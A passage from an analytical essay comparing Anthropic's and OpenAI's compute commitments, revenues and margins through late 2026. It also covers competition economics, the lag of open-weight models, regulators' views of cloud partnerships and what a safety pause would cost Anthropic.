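At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, after a discussion of Sam Altman's spending plans at OpenAI, Amodei said that some companies were "YOLOing", slang for betting everything because you only live once. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* reported that he refused to name them. In the February interview with Patel, he said that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were doing things because they sounded cool.

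He also said Anthropic should buy only as much compute as it could pay for even in its 10th-percentile scenario, an outcome worse than nine in ten of those it considers possible. Under this rule, a company with more cash can order more compute even if its sales forecast stays the same. Anthropic hasn't published the scenarios, so outsiders can't check whether its later contracts satisfy the rule.

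OpenAI defended its approach by arguing that buying too little compute also does harm. In the April memo, it said that Anthropic's customers were suffering from the company's short-sightedness, whereas OpenAI could offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people and be more generous to software developers. Kim agreed and complained that Claude often stopped working because too many people were using it. Anthropic's shortages that spring, and the premium it paid for extra capacity in the summer, support this part of OpenAI's argument.

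OpenAI's revisions lend some support to Amodei. A week after his interview with Patel appeared, OpenAI told investors about the $600 billion target, which was less than half the total it had announced months earlier. Investors were nervous at the time, according to Futurism, but a cut that large suggests OpenAI had probably not treated the first number as a firm plan. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, reported questions in April about whether revenue could keep up with even the lower figure, and noted that ChatGPT had reportedly missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

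Anthropic's obligations then grew quickly, beginning with that spring's deals with Amazon and SpaceX (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The total reached $900.9 billion in November, more than the $730.4 billion in contracts that AIStockWire lists for OpenAI.

Comparing commitments with sales shows how far the two companies' positions have converged. For the end of 2025, the table counts only OpenAI's Oracle and Azure contracts, and takes its revenue from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, who put the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion, of which Anthropic had $9 billion:

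| | Commitments | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $550 billion | $21 billion | 26 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | about $105 billion | $9 billion | 12 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $730.4 billion | $50 billion | 15 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $900.9 billion | $81 billion | 11 |

OpenAI's multiple at the end of 2025 would be 67 if the table used the full $1.4 trillion, so Amodei had good grounds for seeing a difference between the companies when he made the charge. Anthropic's multiple has hardly changed since then, because its obligations and revenue both grew about ninefold. OpenAI's revenue rose much faster than its contracts over the same period.

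The November rows count revenue and contracts differently for the two companies. Counting all of OpenAI's sales through partners, as Anthropic does with its own, would narrow the difference by lowering OpenAI's multiple to about 10. But Anthropic's $900.9 billion covers more kinds of contract than OpenAI's total. On AIStockWire's narrower count of $671.5 billion, Anthropic's multiple is about 8. With both adjustments, Anthropic is now only slightly more cautious by this measure than the company Amodei was criticising.

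### Results up to December 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). In the next table, OpenAI's figures for the first half of the year come from 金融界's *67亿美元 vs 115亿美元！OpenAI被Anthropic反超* (2026), its third-quarter revenue from 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), and its latest loss from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

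| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI with all partner sales (rough) | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $8.0 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$9.3 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $9.4 billion | $1.0 billion | −$12.3 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $14.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$13.5 billion |

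The fourth column adjusts OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's accounting method, which counts resold services at full price. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, as Mills reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Both methods follow American accounting rules. In September OpenAI gave investors a run rate of $70 billion, calculated Anthropic's way, but the figure was $50 billion by its own method. The column multiplies OpenAI's revenue by 1.4, the ratio of those two figures, which may not have been the same in every quarter.

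This correction shrinks Anthropic's third-quarter lead from 70% to about 21%. Anthropic still passed OpenAI in the second quarter, so the accounting doesn't explain why it moved ahead. The correction also doesn't affect the gap in operating results. According to Landymore, OpenAI lost more in the third quarter than Anthropic had lost on operations in its entire history.

OpenAI's revenue run rate then stalled at about $50 billion. At the end of November it was the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). One early tester of GPT-6.2 "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, though he was impressed by its ability to operate a computer. OpenAI replied that it was still early in turning the technology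 into revenue and that its advertising business was growing fast.

| Measure | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Compute spending | 2026 | about $50 billion committed for the year | about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter pace |
| Run-rate revenue | November 2026 | $50 billion, or about $70 billion with all partner sales | $81 billion |
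| Valuation | late 2026 | about $1.25 trillion (November) | about $2.2 trillion (4 December) |
| Cash use | 2026 | on course to burn $45 billion | operations brought in $6.6 billion in nine months |
| Money available | late 2026 | $130 billion (December) | $146.6 billion including credit (September, before the public offering) |
| Customer mix | 2026 | businesses expected to supply over half of revenue by year-end | about 80% from pay-as-you-go business customers (first half) |
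| Epoch AI's benchmark index | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level | Claude Fable 5.2 roughly level |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | November 2026 | 65% | 82% |

The valuations are the least settled figures in the table. On 26 November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and called the two companies neck and neck. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion, including shares promised to employees and others. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Forlini relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering both the valuation and the amount it wanted.

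The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, its $130 billion would last a little over three years. However, its projected burn for 2026 was roughly 80% above its earlier forecast, and its July plan implied burning more than $230 billion more between 2027 and 2030. It would need at least another $100 billion from investors or lenders to carry out that plan.

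In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found the two models about equal on its index, which combines many benchmarks. It also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the answers by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, but Fable averaged 17 points more than Astra. Epoch AI mainly does research and analysis, so the result may not apply to other jobs. However, the result is consistent with programmers' more favourable view of Anthropic's models, and it suggests that models with equal benchmark scores can still differ in ways that paying customers notice.

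### Did more compute bring better results?

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025 to Anthropic's 1.4, and OpenAI's models were no better a year later, but the lead was small. On the invented scale used earlier, where ten times the training compute adds ten points, a 36% advantage would add only 1.3 points.

Research spending gives a somewhat stronger test, because gigawatts also include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill of roughly $7.4 billion. If Anthropic used the same share of its compute for research as it did in early 2026, it spent about $5.4 billion. OpenAI would then have spent about 1.7 times as much, a difference worth 2.2 points. Anthropic made up this difference, perhaps through better methods that gave it as much effective compute, or perhaps by paying less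 for each calculation on Google's and Amazon's chips.

This is evidence that the larger buyer of compute doesn't necessarily get the better model. It is consistent with scaling laws, which describe the benefit of more compute only when other things are equal. A fivefold or tenfold lead in compute would be much harder to overcome with better methods, but neither company had one.

How soon a developer benefits from buying compute also depends on what the compute is for. A developer with customers waiting can turn extra inference capacity into sales within weeks. Research compute takes much longer, since the developer has to run experiments, train a model and release it. OpenAI's larger research budget in 2025 should have shown up in its models by late 2026, when GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. The compute both companies bought in 2026 will mostly produce results in 2027.

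Anthropic's revenue position relative to OpenAI reversed within six months. Its compute spending rose from $3.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it could not have served its new customers without that increase. But its revenue rose more than eightfold while its compute spending tripled, and OpenAI spent more on compute throughout, so something besides the amount it spent made Anthropic's capacity more valuable.

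OpenAI told investors in an April memo that compute was holding products back. By November, according to Landymore's account of the Wall Street Journal's report, its difficulty was that customers had not increased their spending. This also counts against the memo's argument, because more chips help a developer in that position only if it can use them to make a better model.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's rise

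Coding is the most obvious example. 金融界 attributes the rise in Anthropic's revenue almost entirely to Claude Code. An AI agent that writes software for hours uses far more computing than a person asking a few questions, and companies will pay for it because programmers' time is expensive. The price per question can be a misleading measure of total cost. PitchBook's Rolfes argued that Anthropic's best model costs more per use but makes fewer mistakes, so customers run it fewer times and spend less on checking, according to 赵's *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*.

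If a hypothetical model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, a finished task costs $2.50 on average. A model that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time brings that down to $2.00. The second model also takes less work to supervise, since a programmer has fewer failures to find. A company can therefore win a large contract with a modestly more reliable model, even when its benchmark scores are similar to a competitor's.

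OpenAI also sells a coding agent, Codex, which three million people used every week in April, up from two million less than a month earlier. Selling a coding agent was clearly not enough to match Anthropic's growth that spring, which suggests that the quality of the product and the choice of customers also mattered.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses. That focus would explain both its faster sales and its higher revenue per dollar of compute, because it had few free users to support. OpenAI has also been shifting toward businesses, and its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter. Its overall revenue was still flat in the autumn, so customer mix explains that period less fully.

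Timing also mattered. You and Bye point out that fast growth was easier for Anthropic because it was coming from behind, but that can't explain why it kept growing after it passed OpenAI. Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's run rate rose by about $56 billion and OpenAI's by about $19 billion. Because both grew, much of Anthropic's revenue must have come from new spending on AI, not from OpenAI. Companies began buying coding agents in large numbers just when Anthropic had a popular one. A developer that had bought twice the compute for a consumer chatbot would not have benefited as much.

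OpenAI also lost three senior executives. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left after less than a year, and Brad Lightcap and Fidji Simo had already gone. It is unclear whether the departures slowed sales or slow sales led to the departures.

Anthropic's dependence on businesses leaves it exposed to cuts in their AI spending. Axios reported that by June some companies were already reconsidering what they spent on AI and looking for cheaper models. A company with a large monthly bill has more reason to examine the price of each answer than a consumer who pays a fixed subscription.

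## Whether heavy spending keeps competitors out

Anthropic predicted in its 2023 pitch deck that the developers of the best 2025 and 2026 models would be too far ahead for others to catch up in later cycles. This could mean that either one company or a small group pulls away from the rest of the industry. Events up to December 2026 are strong evidence against a single company pulling away. A small group still leads, but its followers are only months behind. Any conclusion is early, because the prediction was about the cycles after the 2026 models.

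### Several companies share the lead

The top score on Epoch AI's benchmark index passed between OpenAI and Google four times from November 2025 to March 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 154.2 in December, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 in February and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 157.7 in March. These differences are within the margin of error, so some of the changes may be noise. But if one company had been pulling away, its lead would have grown beyond that margin.

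Anthropic itself came from behind. Its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, about four points below Gemini 3 Pro. A year later its Fable 5.2 led all proprietary models on a different index, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Companies with enough money have also been able to join late. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, three months after the press described the deck. Two years later, its Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 50 times the figure in the deck. Meta's Muse Spark came within three points of the best score in April 2026.

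The price of competing at the frontier has risen, though. Anthropic's research budget was about $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. A newcomer that matched that rate for two years would spend about $39 billion, almost eight times what Anthropic sought to raise in 2023, and would still need chips to serve customers. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantial companies that sell access to closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States. Both facts fit the milder version of the deck's claim, that a small group stays ahead.

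### How far behind are the followers?

Many of the closest followers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that others can run the models themselves. Raschka measured how long these models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

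If compute produced a growing lead, flagship open models should have fallen further behind as the leaders' spending multiplied, but their lags show no upward trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 95 days behind in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

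Open-weight models lag further behind on other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on computer security tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| What the test compares | Source | Lag behind the leaders |
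|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models from January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Computer security | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
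| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Chinese models compared with American ones since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to practical work, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The leaders may also be further ahead than these figures suggest, since Raschka notes that they could have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A lag measured in months can also hide a sizeable difference in quality. On a separate index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

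Some followers keep their model weights private. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba did so with Qwen4-Max, which it launched in mid-November 2026 as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it depends less than Moonshot on other companies to serve its customers.

Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, about an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. It scored less than two points below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released almost six months earlier.

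If the cost of a given quality falls fourfold a year, as Amodei said, waiting six months would halve the compute Moonshot needed. The remaining five- or sixfold difference must have another explanation. Moonshot may have had better methods or a model that does better on benchmarks than elsewhere, or Epoch AI's estimates may be wrong. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Whatever the explanation, reaching the frontier of six months ago costs much less than extending it.

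A lead of a few months would be worth little if customers left as soon as a cheaper model caught up. In the earlier example of a model that needs four months of sales to repay its final training run, the developer would lose $250 million if all its customers left after three months. Customers have not left like this so far. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the quarter when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

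### Capacity as a deterrent

Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an incumbent, a company already in the market, could keep rivals out by building more capacity than it needs and threatening to use all of it if one entered. Prices would then fall too low for the newcomer to make money. Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that a newcomer would believe this threat only if using the capacity would still be in the incumbent's interest after the newcomer entered. In his model, capacity deters rivals because the incumbent has already paid for it and ignores that cost when deciding how much to sell.

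Suppose the price of a unit of AI service is $100 minus the number of units on sale. Capacity costs $30 per unit, and running it costs $10 more. A newcomer also has to spend $200 on research. If neither company has bought capacity, each treats $40 as the cost of one more unit. Each then sells 20 units at $60. The newcomer enters because it earns $400 before research, which is more than the $200 the research costs.

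If the incumbent has already bought the capacity and can't get its money back, one more unit costs it only $10, and it sells 40 units. The newcomer's best response is to sell 10 units at $50 each, which leaves $100 to cover its research. That isn't enough, so the newcomer stays out.

The result changes if the incumbent can rent its capacity to someone else. Each unit it sells then costs it the rent it could have had, so it competes less aggressively:

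| Share of capacity cost the incumbent can recover | Incumbent sells | Newcomer sells | Price | Newcomer's profit after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 10 | $50 | −$100 |
| half | 30 | 15 | $55 | $25 |
| all | 20 | 20 | $60 | $200 |

The example also shows why Spence's threat is not credible. An incumbent with 60 units of capacity could push the price down to $40, the newcomer's cost, by selling all 60. But if the newcomer entered anyway and sold 10 units, the incumbent would earn more by selling 40 than 60. A well-informed newcomer would expect this and ignore the other 20 units.

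Anthropic's contracts partly fit Dixit's model. Anthropic treats about $682 billion of its obligations as firm, and its take-or-pay terms would give it good reason to cut prices if demand were weak, which would hurt any company trying to enter the market.

However, compute keeps some value in other uses. SpaceX had chips it didn't need for its own models and rented them to Anthropic, and Anthropic could move idle chips to research even if its contracts did not let it sublet them. This puts Anthropic closer to the middle row of the table than the top one. The SpaceX contracts commit Anthropic even less, because it can leave them at 90 days' notice.

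Anthropic was also short of compute in 2026, so it had no spare capacity to threaten rivals with, and they had a chance to win the customers it could not serve well. Its main competitors are already in the market with large contracts of their own. If demand fell, Anthropic and its competitors would have the same reason to cut prices, so Anthropic's commitments would make a price war worse without driving out OpenAI or Google.

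### Taking chips and power from rivals

When chips and electricity are scarce, a large order can leave less for everyone else. A developer that can't get enough of them as a result may fall behind even if it has good researchers and plenty of money.

Anthropic's share of new capacity gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to between 3 and 4 in 2026, an increase of 1.6 to 2.6 gigawatts. Amodei put the industry's additions at 10 to 15 gigawatts, so Anthropic's share would be 11% to 26%. Figures from the same two sources imply a share of 8% to 17% for 2027. A buyer of that size can raise prices, but most new capacity would still go to others.

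Economists call deliberately driving up competitors' expenses "raising rivals' costs", after work by Steven Salop and David Scheffman in 1983. It pays only if rivals' costs rise by more than the buyer's own. Suppose Anthropic's orders raised all compute prices by 10%. At its third-quarter pace of about $40 billion a year, Anthropic would pay $4 billion more, and OpenAI would pay $5 billion more on its $50 billion budget, a difference that would hardly justify the expense. Anthropic would gain more if it had fixed its own prices in long contracts before the increase, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was itself paying extra for short-term capacity.

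There is little public evidence that Anthropic's orders deprived any particular rival of chips. The nearest case is Moonshot. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. But US export controls, which limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, are a more likely cause of the shortage than Anthropic's purchases. The sudden rush of customers would have strained even a company with normal access to chips.

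A shortage of electricity is more likely than a shortage of chips to keep competitors out. Factories can make more chips within a year or two, but a site with permits and a large grid connection is harder to replace. The five Fluidstack sites described earlier will have about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and other developers can't use it while Anthropic does. To show that this held a rival back, someone would have to identify one that wanted such a site and could not find another.

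Moonshot also worked around its chip shortage by publishing Kimi K3's weights, which let other organisations run the model on their own computers. A developer without enough chips can therefore still take customers from Anthropic, though much of the revenue from serving them goes to whoever runs the model.

### Why a few companies might keep their margins

In February 2026, Amodei gave a milder forecast than his company's deck, telling Patel that he did not expect AI to become a monopoly. He said monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. He compared AI to cloud computing, where high entry costs leave room for "three, maybe four" companies.

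He imagined someone offering $100 billion to enter such an industry. The investor would have to bet that a new company could learn everything the existing ones know how to do. Even if the company succeeded, its entry would lower the profits that had attracted the investor.

Amodei named the Cournot equilibrium as his model. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed companies that each choose how much to produce, after which the market sets the price. Each company holds back a little because it knows that more output would lower the price of everything it sells. With identical companies, the result is

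price = cost + (highest price anyone would pay − cost) ÷ (number of companies + 1).

In the earlier example, the highest price is $100 and the cost is $40. If every company also has to spend $200 on research, the market has room for three:

| Companies | Price | Profit of each before research | Profit of each after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $900 | $700 |
| 2 | $60 | $400 | $200 |
| 3 | $55 | $225 | $25 |
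| 4 | $52 | $144 | −$56 |

Each new company lowers the price, but even with four companies the price stays above $40. Research costs limit the number of companies, and the gap between price and cost pays for the research.

Growth in a market often doesn't make room for more companies. John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). When companies can spend more to improve their products, and customers prefer the better product, growth leads them to raise their research or advertising budgets. If the number of customers in the example doubled, profits before research would double too, and a fourth company could make money if the research budget stayed the same. But if the research budget also doubled, to $400, the market would still have room for only three.

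Sutton's theory fits frontier AI well. Revenue and research budgets have grown greatly since 2023, and only a few companies sell frontier models. The theory predicts that the market will stay concentrated, but it doesn't predict that the same company will keep leading it. Anthropic could be right that few companies can afford to build frontier models and still stop being one of them.

Whether those few companies keep their margins depends on how they compete. In another standard model, the Bertrand model, companies with identical products choose prices instead of quantities. Each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than its rivals, so two companies are enough to push the price down to cost.

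In 1983, David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that companies that first choose capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's result, because none of them can serve the whole market. AI developers order compute a year or two ahead, so their finding supports Amodei's choice of model while capacity is scarce. If several developers had idle chips, their competition would look more like Bertrand's, and they could keep cutting prices below the full cost of their computers because take-or-pay contracts would oblige them to pay for the compute whether or not they used it.

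Amodei's other defence is that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He said that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even at different types of coding. A customer who prefers Claude for a particular job will not leave over a small price difference. Anthropic's 85% gross margin in the first half of 2026 is consistent with this, but compute was scarce then, so the margin can't show what customers would do if every developer had capacity to spare.

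Patel replied that the quality of the alternative limits a developer's margin. He argued that the frontier companies keep their profits only if they keep improving faster than others can copy them. Amodei disagreed that profits require endless progress, but his answer assumed few competitors. Open-weight models cast doubt on that assumption, because any company with suitable computers can run one and sell access to it.

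### Open-weight models and price cuts

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on one index cost 30% as much. If Anthropic had charged 30% of its prices in the third quarter of 2026, it would have earned $5.1 billion from the same usage instead of $17.0 billion. At those prices, Anthropic would have needed almost twice the usage to pay that quarter's compute bill.

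Price lists exaggerate the difference in cost when the more expensive model needs fewer attempts to finish a job. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is also a longstanding supporter of open software, but its data suggest where open models will compete hardest. It used METR's measurements of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would take. Mozilla found that both open and closed models can handle tasks under eight hours. Closed models also handled tasks of eight to twelve hours, and open models reached that length about 4.4 months later.

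Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection is open to doubt because the trends rest on few models and open models lag further behind on private tests.

Interconnects expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The price of old tasks may collapse while customers pay well for new ones. This supports Amodei's view of margins, but only for companies whose models keep gaining new abilities. Anthropic would have to keep spending heavily on research to earn the margin that pays for its computers.

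Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive, automated work. It suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which would give companies with more customers an advantage that rivals could not buy with chips or copy from a research paper. The newsletter thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to attract further investment. Moonshot, for example, may be able to build good models cheaply but still struggle to pay for the next one if other companies earn most of the money from running them.

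Anthropic's capacity gives it little protection against cheaper models, because its pay-as-you-go customers can move part of their work to one while Anthropic still owes the same minimum payments.

### Suppliers that also compete

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX sell Anthropic computing capacity while making or selling rival AI, such as Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, so they earn money whichever one a customer chooses.

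Forlini reported that Anthropic called its relationship with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex" in its S-1. Anthropic warned that they could favour their own computing needs and use what they learned about its business to "inform their competitive strategies". Companies list many remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz described most S-1s as boilerplate. The warnings are not evidence that the suppliers have harmed Anthropic.

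Google's main reason to keep supplying Anthropic is its cloud contract with the company, worth at least $121.3 billion. Google also has a stake in Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) reported was about 14% in June and capped by contract at 15%. The stake is a weak restraint on Google because if Gemini took $1 billion of profit from Claude, Google would gain $1 billion and its share of Anthropic's loss would be only $140 million.

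Amazon also has reasons both to support Anthropic and to compete with it. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But an open-weight model from Amazon could draw business to its cloud and away from Anthropic.

Google has an advantage in a long contest because it doesn't need Anthropic or OpenAI to succeed in order to pay for its computers. It would probably be among Amodei's "three, maybe four" companies. Axios warned in June 2026 that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", noting that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out, about as much as Anthropic's public offering. Google also designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases, so some of Anthropic's spending helps a competitor develop better chips.

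OpenAI similarly depends on Microsoft, which also owns part of it. Cape Fear Advisors found that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. An independent developer can build better models than its supplier and still pay that supplier much of the revenue they bring in.

### What competition authorities have done

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It drew on documents the FTC obtained using its legal powers. The cloud companies received shares of revenue or equity, and some rights to be consulted or to limit what their partners did. The developers promised to spend much of the invested money on their partners' cloud services.

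FTC staff identified three ways the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers might harm competition. The partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for a developer to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The third concern closely matches Anthropic's later warning to its investors, and it carries more weight because the officials who raised it had read the contracts. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

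Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered only whether Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic counted as mergers that it could investigate. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's did not, because Anthropic's British revenue was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was too small. In November it cleared Google's investment after finding that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

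The reasoning in the Amazon case no longer applies because Anthropic's revenue has grown. Parliament has raised the revenue threshold to £100 million, but that is well under 1% of Anthropic's current worldwide sales. The Google decision depended on control rather than revenue. The suppliers' formal power is still limited, because their non-voting shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a merger test based on votes and influence can miss a supplier's power over prices and delivery dates.

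After a court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, the US Department of Justice proposed in November 2024 requiring Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped this demand in March 2025 because of possible unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. A separate consumer lawsuit in September 2026 concerned an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow down, not their ties to suppliers.

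Investment by cloud suppliers has also increased competition, which makes it harder for regulators to decide how to respond. Google and Amazon helped Anthropic, then a young company, challenge OpenAI, which had Microsoft's backing. Forcing them to sell their stakes might have reduced their influence, but a ban on such investments in 2023 could have left Anthropic without the compute it needed to catch up. Rules could instead prohibit suppliers from misusing a developer's confidential information or cutting off its computing capacity to favour their own models. Such rules would address the FTC staff's concerns more directly while still letting cloud companies finance new rivals.

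## How fixed commitments affect safety decisions and slowing down

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, yet it is one of the largest buyers of the computing power that makes AI more powerful. Its justification is that others will build frontier models whether or not it does, that a developer can study the dangers of the most capable models only if it has them, and that leading developers have more influence over rivals and governments. According to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic has argued for years that it would rather be at the frontier itself than leave it to companies it trusts less.

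Since the pitch deck became public in 2023, critics have objected that Anthropic's fundraising speeds up the race the company warns about. They argue that each large round gives OpenAI and Google a reason to spend more and release sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Some took the milder view at the time that Anthropic was only keeping pace, since its planned model was no larger than GPT-4.

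Anthropic has had some of the influence it hoped for. Many companies modelled their safety policies on its own, according to GovAI, a research centre that the essay cites. Having a frontier model also put Anthropic in a position to limit how the US military used its AI. In early 2026 it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost a $200 million contract.

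Anthropic's direct effect on the frontier is probably small, because OpenAI's and Google's best models are close to its own. Its effect on rivals' budgets is harder to measure and may be larger. OpenAI's April 2026 memo compared the two companies' computing capacity in gigawatts, and three months later OpenAI raised its spending plans. So the critics are probably right that Anthropic speeds up AI development. Whether its influence justifies this speedup depends partly on whether it would stop if its models became too dangerous, and on what stopping would cost.

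### What a pause would cost

Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, an average of about $194 million a day. Under its take-or-pay contracts, it owes this amount whether or not it trains models. A pause in training therefore wouldn't add to what Anthropic owes, but it wouldn't save money either, as it could for a developer that rented chips by the hour and stopped paying for idle ones.

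Anthropic could still use its chips for other work if it halted training. If a halt freed a quarter of its capacity, that would be about $48 million worth of compute a day. At $3 of sales per dollar of serving compute, as in Amodei's example, those chips could support about $145 million a day in extra sales. This assumes customers are waiting for capacity, as they were in the spring of 2026. If they aren't, safety researchers could use the chips at almost no extra cost. In the short run, a halt might cost little or even raise revenue.

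The larger cost comes later, when the next model is late. Suppose revenue grows by 5% a month from its third-quarter pace, close to what Anthropic's share price at the end of November required, and a halt postpones all of that growth by its own length:

| Length of halt | Revenue lost in first year | Revenue lost in second year | Second-year revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | $170 billion |
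| 1 month | $4.5 billion | $8.1 billion | $162 billion |
| 3 months | $12.1 billion | $23.1 billion | $147 billion |
| 6 months | $20.2 billion | $43.1 billion | $127 billion |

The table probably overstates the early losses, because Anthropic could keep finding new customers for its existing models. It also leaves out customers who would switch permanently to a rival. On these numbers, Anthropic could afford a halt of a few months. With a six-month halt, second-year revenue would barely exceed the compute bill, which averages $117 billion a year from late 2027, and Anthropic would still have to pay salaries and other costs.

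Investors and lenders might react much sooner. If a halt slowed sales, Anthropic could also miss the revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding, just when Anthropic needed the money.

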